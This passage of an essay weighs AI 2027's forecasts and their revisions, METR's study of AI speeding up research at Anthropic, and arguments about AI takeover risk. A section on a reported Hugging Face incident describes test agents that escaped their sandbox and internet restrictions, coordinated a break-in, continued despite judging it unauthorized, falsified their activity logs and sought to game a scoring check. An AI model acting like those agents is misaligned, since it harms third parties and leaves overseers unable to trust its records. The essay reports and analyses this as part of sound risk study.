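AI 2027 favored its other model, which starts from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation used dates they had typed in themselves instead of this curve. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" didn't come from either model.

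Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one argument for superexponential growth. They still thought such growth plausible at long horizons, because someone who can complete a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a thousand-year one. Even without such growth, they said, their other assumptions gave more than a 10 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They also defended using judgement to adjust the results, since nobody has data on every factor that matters, and called their model the least bad one available.

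That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it concedes much of the criticism. The 2027 date came mostly from the judgement of a few well-informed people, not from METR's data alone, and the model showed that the date was consistent with some reasonable assumptions. Their judgement does deserve some weight. By AI 2027's own account, Kokotajlo got many things wrong in a scenario he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT, but he foresaw American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

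### Grades and changing dates

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published early in the year, put quantitative progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The forecast also predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

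As with Kurzweil's scores, the result depends on how the grader counts. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75 percent instead of 65, because seven of them are about computing power, which mostly kept pace with the forecast. Time horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

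The grades for 2025 are also weak evidence about whether an explosion will happen, since someone who expects steady progress and someone who expects an explosion in 2027 can make the same predictions for 2025. The same is true of benchmark scores in general. Forecasters' 2025 predictions were too high as a whole, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that this shouldn't change their views much. Some people expect human-level AI to arrive late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward it, not because they expect low scores.

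In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It rated the section on China mostly wrong, because the government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario describes. It rated the scenario's placement of Chinese models six months behind as about right.

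The forecasters' predicted dates have changed much more than the grades. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
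| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. Some exaggerated the change by comparing the year he had considered most likely, 2027, with his new median. But his median did move later after publication, by about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved by about four. Lifland attributed part of his change to corrections in the model.

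In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

By August, Lifland and colleagues had also lost confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They came to prefer *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that its doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated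 coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it would arrive in November 2027.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Uplift is hard to measure. In a randomized trial METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these estimates were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

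People inside the companies report much larger gains. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimated their coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. By autumn 2026, staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Staff were guessing how long their work would otherwise have taken. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a similar survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate. If staff exaggerate by a constant amount, the trend could still be correct, but their enthusiasm may have grown, which would inflate the later estimates.

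Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement.

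An AI system can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up progress much, for instance if people still have to do the slowest parts. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of progress itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, which implies that it had not yet found a sustained doubling it could attribute to AI.

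The best outside evidence came days later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

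The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

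Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to know by how much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The released models alone also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

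Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so its data can't confirm or rule this out. The data do make it likely that AI is now noticeably speeding up AI research, but they also suggest that the loop is much weaker than the staff surveys imply. If people really are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, something else must be limiting progress, such as the computing power available for experiments.

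A doubled rate isn't an explosion either, and growing difficulty could still cancel the gain, as in Bostrom's equation. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra warns that superintelligence could be less than a year away, but she calls this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only if the acceleration compounds.

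### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed the *AI 2027* team's dates again. It estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November.

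All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely only on AIs for its research than on the world's best human team working without AI. Lifland's previous median estimate had been around 2030. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. They called for an urgent pause because they thought companies were not on track to give such a system safe goals before using it to build its successors.

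They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the new rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending reported uplift gave mid-2028. They also went back to the model that had failed to predict METR's result and kept only the simulated futures that matched the result, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring those futures to match a smaller effect in May as well moved the date later. This method deserves less weight than the others because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. The forecasters suspected that the model was wrong but hadn't worked out why.

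By another measure, AI is behind the scenario. A typical run of the original model predicts an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The best result METR published in May was 3.1 hours. To match the prediction, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months, or about every six weeks. One of the two measures is probably misleading, because AI is unlikely to be months ahead of the scenario in its effect on research while so far behind it in the tasks it can do.

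In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought anyone astonished by METR's report should have paid more attention to what the companies had been saying for months.

### What frequent revision achieves

Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 since 2005, although his own price data now imply the 2070s. *AI 2027* published its code, paid a critic who found mistakes, and graded its original scenario instead of quietly replacing it. This makes its forecast much easier to correct than Kurzweil's, and readers can see which observation changed which number.

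Revising the dates hasn't yet made the forecast reliable. Dates that move in both directions are better than dates that always slip, but Lifland's date moved by about three years after a report whose plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3, and another report could easily move it back. The forecasters could show that their probabilities can be trusted only with many short-range forecasts that came true about as often as they said. One such forecast, of the pace of progress in November 2026, did badly.

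Since August the forecasts have also assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. That is reasonable for people calling for a pause who don't want to predict whether they will get one. But if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and companies have slowed down even slightly, the forecasters and their critics can argue about who was right.

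## Risk arguments that need no intelligence explosion

In Bostrom's book and in *AI 2027*, machines become dangerous soon after they start improving themselves. Several other well-known arguments for AI risk don't require that step, though most still assume that AI will surpass people at important kinds of work. The skeptics' first premise, that warnings of AI risk rest on singularity forecasts, therefore does not hold for every serious warning.

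### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

The premises are about AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

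| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
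| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

The 65 percent in the first row is an ordinary timeline forecast, which the report doesn't defend. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own number. Dividing the product by 0.65 gives about 8 percent, the chance of catastrophe if people can build such systems by 2070. A skeptic who lowers the first probability to 20 percent and accepts the rest gets an overall risk of 1.6 percent.

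The speed of progress also matters. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only a 40 percent probability, partly because a slow takeoff would leave people time to respond after a disaster costing a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If a slow takeoff cut that probability to 20 percent, the overall probability would fall by half.

The risk wouldn't fall to zero without an intelligence explosion, because control could also fail gradually. Like Vinge, Carlsmith worried that competition would favour less careful developers. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after its release, until seeking power became worth the risk of getting caught.

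All these probabilities are guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

Carlsmith's estimate may also be biased too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower overall probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but he didn't think this ruled out the bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The estimate is most useful for locating a disagreement, since anyone who finds 5 percent absurdly high can say which premise's probability is too high.

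### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on Carlsmith's assumption that machines seek power. In its scenario, people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its users asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on those wages, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people want. AI could also replace people as artists and companions, which would give it influence over culture.

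Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. They compare such a state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent loss of influence alone as a catastrophe. To share their concern, a reader who worries only about extinction must also accept that the milder outcome would turn into the worse one.

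The scenario assumes machines that outcompete people in almost every social role, but it includes no sudden jump in ability and no date. This assumption is broader than Carlsmith's and close to the "high-level machine intelligence" in AI Impacts' surveys.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. He says the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off a major social conflict before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

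Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect companies that keep people in charge to lose to those that don't, and countries that give up the benefits of AI to become weaker than their rivals. Resistance to a useful technology can still succeed, as it did when a public backlash held back nuclear power in many countries. But those countries could use other fuels instead, while a country that refused to use AI workers might have no comparable substitute. Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than the scenario suggests, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

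The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assumes less about future AI than either of these arguments. It describes risks while allowing that progress may plateau or accelerate, and any risk that would remain after a plateau doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Its authors include Hinton and Russell, as well as Felten, who rejects the singularity, and Acemoglu, who distrusts long-range forecasts. Their work on the same report doesn't mean they agree about extinction, but it shows that people can take AI's dangers seriously without believing in a singularity.

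### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI system has to break into software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products do.

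Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

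OpenAI was slow to notice. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and a team at the company saw some of this activity later that month. In early July, OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, but the staff didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and the agents were communicating again by July 8. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

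The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and METR found that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. The agents already had answers to submit, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how this program worked, rather than at stealing answers as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

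This behaviour fits Bostrom's claim that some things are useful for almost any goal. To pass a test, the agents collected passwords, information and control of other computers. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for whatever might help the group. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but continued anyway. In about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of what they had done, always on a small scale. This is worrying because people depend on these records to oversee the agents.

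METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI did, and found that one training run had increasingly rewarded complex cheating, which may have contributed to the behaviour.

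The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its current systems for days without knowing it. It is also some evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, since OpenAI had not meant to build a model that would attack another company to pass a test. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

The evidence about extinction is much weaker. The agents got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Their activity wound down after many of their runs ended, and nothing in the two reports suggests that they had plans beyond the test. Nobody knows whether similar agents would have seriously harmed people if that had seemed useful. METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

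OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and responded by locking away the model, delaying some training and tightening its security. Carlsmith expected such warnings, and he gave his fourth premise a probability of only 65 percent partly because people might respond to them. If developers keep responding well to small failures, large ones become less likely, although a more capable system might be better at hiding its failures.

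### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and then reorganize their work around those products. Manufacturers gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

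Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think people can still keep capable systems from gaining much power, with methods such as limited access rights, continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown. In their view, this would work even if AI research sped up enormously, because AI does harm mainly when people put it to use.

They also doubt that anyone would give an important job to a machine that misunderstands its instructions. A robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible might steal paperclips or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled a factory. They treat deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it.

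For these reasons, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. But a speculative risk can still be worth taking seriously, which is why astronomers kept watching the asteroid.

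Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

The Hugging Face incident offers some support for their view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. If so, existing security measures could have stopped it.

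The incident also challenges their claim that the danger comes mainly from AI that people are already using. The model responsible was still in testing, and it harmed a company that had no part in the test. Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes before its release. The agents exploited flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and they regained internet access within days of OpenAI's repairs. Ordinary security can probably handle systems like these, but it will have to work much faster and cover the developers' laboratories.

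Testing also provides less protection if a system behaves differently when it expects people to check its work. The agents' attempts to falsify their records show that a developer can't always trust a system's record of its own actions, though they don't show that the agents had hidden long-term goals.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. The objection is fair, since a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the word "normal" may have misled some readers. They expect AI to have effects nobody can foresee and want governments to build up their ability to adapt.

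Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues largely about whether human oversight helps or hurts a company. They think it helps, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among developers of self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media companies had weaker incentives to avoid harm, partly because the harm is hard to trace to a particular product. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be even harder to trace. They also leave out military AI, where rivalry may give governments the strongest reason to hand decisions to machines.

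### What each risk requires

| Risk | AI it requires | Dependence on a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack computer systems without instructions to do so | Present systems | None |
| People gradually lose influence | AI that outcompetes people in almost every role | In part |
| AI systems seize power over several years | AI better than the best people at tasks that bring power | In part |
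| One system overpowers everyone within days or weeks | Superintelligence that arrives too fast for rivals to catch up | Wholly |

Both risks in the middle rows require machines to overtake people at important kinds of work, as Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, but neither requires an intelligence explosion or depends on a particular date. Faster progress would make both more likely by leaving people less time to respond.

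The skeptics' first premise is therefore true of Bostrom's sudden takeover but not of AI risk in general. Someone who thinks AI will never surpass people in these ways can still reject both of the middle risks. But failed predictions about when AI would do so are weak evidence that it never will, and a skeptic who relies on human institutions instead has to explain why they would keep functioning once machines did most of the work.

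## Whether AI warnings belong with failed prophecies

Many skeptics treat AI warnings as another prophecy that the world is about to end, rather than arguing with them premise by premise. They think they can know that such a prophecy will fail without studying it closely.

This view reached a large audience in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent, a figure Hinton called "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. An article in the British magazine Prospect lamented that so few journalists asked where these claims had come from.

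A week later Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, was blunter on Fox News. Townhall (2026) quotes him blaming effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that he considers the dominant culture of the AI companies. He called it "a doomsday cult" that had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing".

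Sankar combined three arguments. He said that the fear comes from an ideology, that it looks like a religion, and that people have repeated it for decades, which implies that it should have come true by now. Each argument needs a separate test, because a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Where the warnings came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the fullest argument from origin in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The rationalists here are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking.

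Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which includes transhumanism, to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it both hope superintelligence will bring utopia, and that both neglect the people AI harms now.

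Much of this shared history is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both spent formative years on the Extropians' email list, and Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that Yudkowsky "defected from the optimists' camp".

The history matters more when someone has to take the warner's word. A television viewer who hears "more than 10 percent" can't check the number, and can only ask how much Hubinger and Hinton know, what they stand to gain, and whether everyone around them already agreed. Prospect's complaint is fair here, because building language models makes someone an expert on language models but doesn't teach them whether governments and armies could stop one.

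A reader can check an argument with written premises without trusting its author. Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, is true or false regardless of whom he associates with. Gebru and Torres make this kind of argument themselves when they say that engineers test a product against its intended uses, so nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything. A singularitarian could accept this warning about AGI without accepting their claims about eugenics.

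Other skeptics trace the fear to fiction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people worry about mainly because of films and science fiction. Prospect follows the story from *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity.

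A century of such stories does make the idea come easily to people, which is a good reason to ask whether they have any other evidence for it. But an idea from fiction can still come true. Jules Verne wrote a novel about men flying around the Moon a century before the Apollo 8 crew did it. Mounk also mentioned in passing that AI systems learn from text that includes these stories and might pick up from them how an AI is supposed to behave, in which case fiction would add to the danger as well as the fear.

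Another common theory is that AI companies invented the danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win regulations that shut out competitors. Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites AI Impacts' latest survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

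This is good evidence against a plot, despite the survey's low response rate. It is weaker evidence against Prospect's claim that the industry has come to believe its own myth, because people can sincerely share a mistaken belief.

The argument from origin can also be used against any side. Palantir sells AI software, so Sankar has a commercial reason to prefer light regulation. That doesn't make him wrong, but his chronology does. The field took its name from a conference in 1956, and Turing and Wiener had both published or broadcast their worries by 1960. Someone who warned about the technology before it existed at least wasn't reacting to a fashion.

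Many attacks of this kind omit the premise connecting a person's background to the truth of their beliefs. Alexander has complained about critics who say that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally, and in *Real Americans On AI* he wishes such critics "would complete their syllogisms". Someone who dismisses a view because ordinary Americans find its holders strange would have to add that ordinary Americans are never wrong about such things, which hardly anyone would say explicitly.

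Prospect also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, as saying that rules built around a "future fantasy" make people "lose sight of where the real power lies". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a conflict of identities between people who worry about AI's present effects and people who worry about its future powers. It says the conflict came into the open after the call for a pause in March 2023. One group may well be taking attention from the other, but that could happen whether or not the danger of extinction is real, so it isn't evidence about whether the warnings are true.

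### What the warnings resemble

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared AI futurism with apocalyptic religion in detail. He found the main features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the books of Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers. Both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad sides, feel trapped in the present world and in the body, and look forward to a new world whose inhabitants will have better bodies. The modern writers expect technology, rather than God, to create this new world.

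Geraci was writing mostly about hopes, and the comparison fits Kurzweil better than it fits the warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay generally skeptical of technological doom, distinguishes Christian millenarian movements, which expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, from modern prophets of technological doom, who expect society's destruction. The standard AI warning also has no chosen people, because those who believed it die with everyone else.

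Still, many of the same people expect a paradise if AI goes well. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker mocks them for moving on from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers" (quoted in the economics blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The destruction they predict also resembles a New Testament motif, in which a false peace comes before sudden destruction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the worse ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

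None of this settles whether the warnings are true. An astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for the Earth would have to announce fire from the sky, the end of the world and survival for a few who had prepared. That would sound like the Book of Revelation, but people would still need to check the asteroid's orbit to find out whether it was true.

Still, resemblance can be a reason to examine how a group holds its beliefs, especially how it responds when a prediction fails. William Miller, an American farmer and preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers later settled on October 22, 1844. When the day passed, some of them concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, a claim nobody could check.

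The *AI 2027* team has behaved quite differently, correcting its model and its dates in public. Yudkowsky is a harder case because his early dates have all passed and his book gives none. Someone who has found no reliable way to date an event ought to stop giving dates, though a skeptic could compare him to a preacher who has learned not to name the day. His bet with Caplan still commits him to a date.

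Religious language can also narrow a debate, whoever uses it. Sankar said that the AI companies want to create "a machine god". Once people argue over whether a coming god will be kind or cruel, they tend to skip earlier questions, such as whether machines far more intelligent than people are possible, whether such a machine would need goals of its own, whether present methods lead there, and who would own it. A person can have doubts about any of these without taking a position on whether the machine would be kind or cruel.

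### How similar warnings turned out

Past predictions of doom can be used to argue against AI warnings without any comparison with religion. A Palladium essay lists technological dooms that many people expected within living memory: nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilization has survived all of them so far, and the essay concludes that the demand for such apocalypses "is much greater than the supply".

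This appetite is fairly recent. Palladium finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. In the later nineteenth century, intellectuals discussed what would happen when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no interest. The first prediction of technological apocalypse to catch on came right after the First World War, when writers across the West began to expect that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilization. That history suggests the fear spreads at least partly for social reasons. Palladium grants that each prediction still has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

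How much should a run of failures count? Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer for someone who knows nothing except the record. After n trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

1/(n + 2)

Palladium's four dooms and the fear of the interwar years make five failures, so the rule gives 1/7, or about 14 percent, which is higher than Carlsmith's estimate for AI. This is not a real forecast, since the rule begins from almost total ignorance and people know a good deal about AI. But it shows how little five cases can prove. To get below 1 percent, a skeptic would need 99 comparable and largely independent failures.

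Skeptics and believers can both get the conclusion they want by choosing which cases to compare with AI. A skeptic could reach 99 failed prophecies by including every sect that set a date for the end of the world, but then Miller's calculations from the Book of Daniel would count as evidence against a claim about how computer systems behave. A believer could instead group AI with the arrival of people on continents full of large animals, most of which soon died out.

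Even within a sensible class of past warnings, whether a warning failed can depend on which claim is scored. In 1932 the writer T. A. Rickard warned that civilization might go down "the steep slope of perdition" unless people mended their ways, and others predicted that bombers would attack whole cities, which happened within a decade. The interwar warning failed as a prediction that weapons would end civilization, but it correctly predicted that the next war would be even more destructive than the last. Someone who had ignored it because earlier prophets were wrong would have been badly prepared.

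Rickard's warning was also conditional. Palladium notes that writers of his time thought disaster was avoidable, and that their fears drew support to the League of Nations and to a treaty limiting warships. A predicted disaster may not happen because people heeded the warning. Every failed prophet can use that excuse, so anyone who offers it should be able to say what people did and why it worked. Arms control and deterrence may have prevented a nuclear war, but the League didn't prevent the Second World War.

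Forecasts of human extinction raise a further problem, because nobody can live to see one come true. Suppose five such forecasts each had a 50 percent chance of being right. Humanity would survive all five only once in 32 times. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would survive about 95 percent of the time. An observer on another planet who saw people still alive would have good evidence for the 1 percent figure. In either case, people on Earth would find that all five forecasts had failed, because otherwise they wouldn't be alive to check. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival.

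This gives only limited help to people who warn of AI. Most of the disasters on Palladium's list would have left survivors. Famine or the end of coal would have killed a great many people and ruined states, but plenty of witnesses would have remained to confirm the predictions. So skeptics can still use much of the evidence about collapse, and lose mainly the evidence about extinction. To judge the risk of extinction, it makes more sense to study smaller disasters and near misses, which leave witnesses and records. The attack on Hugging Face is a very small example for AI.

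### Predictions that AI would stop improving

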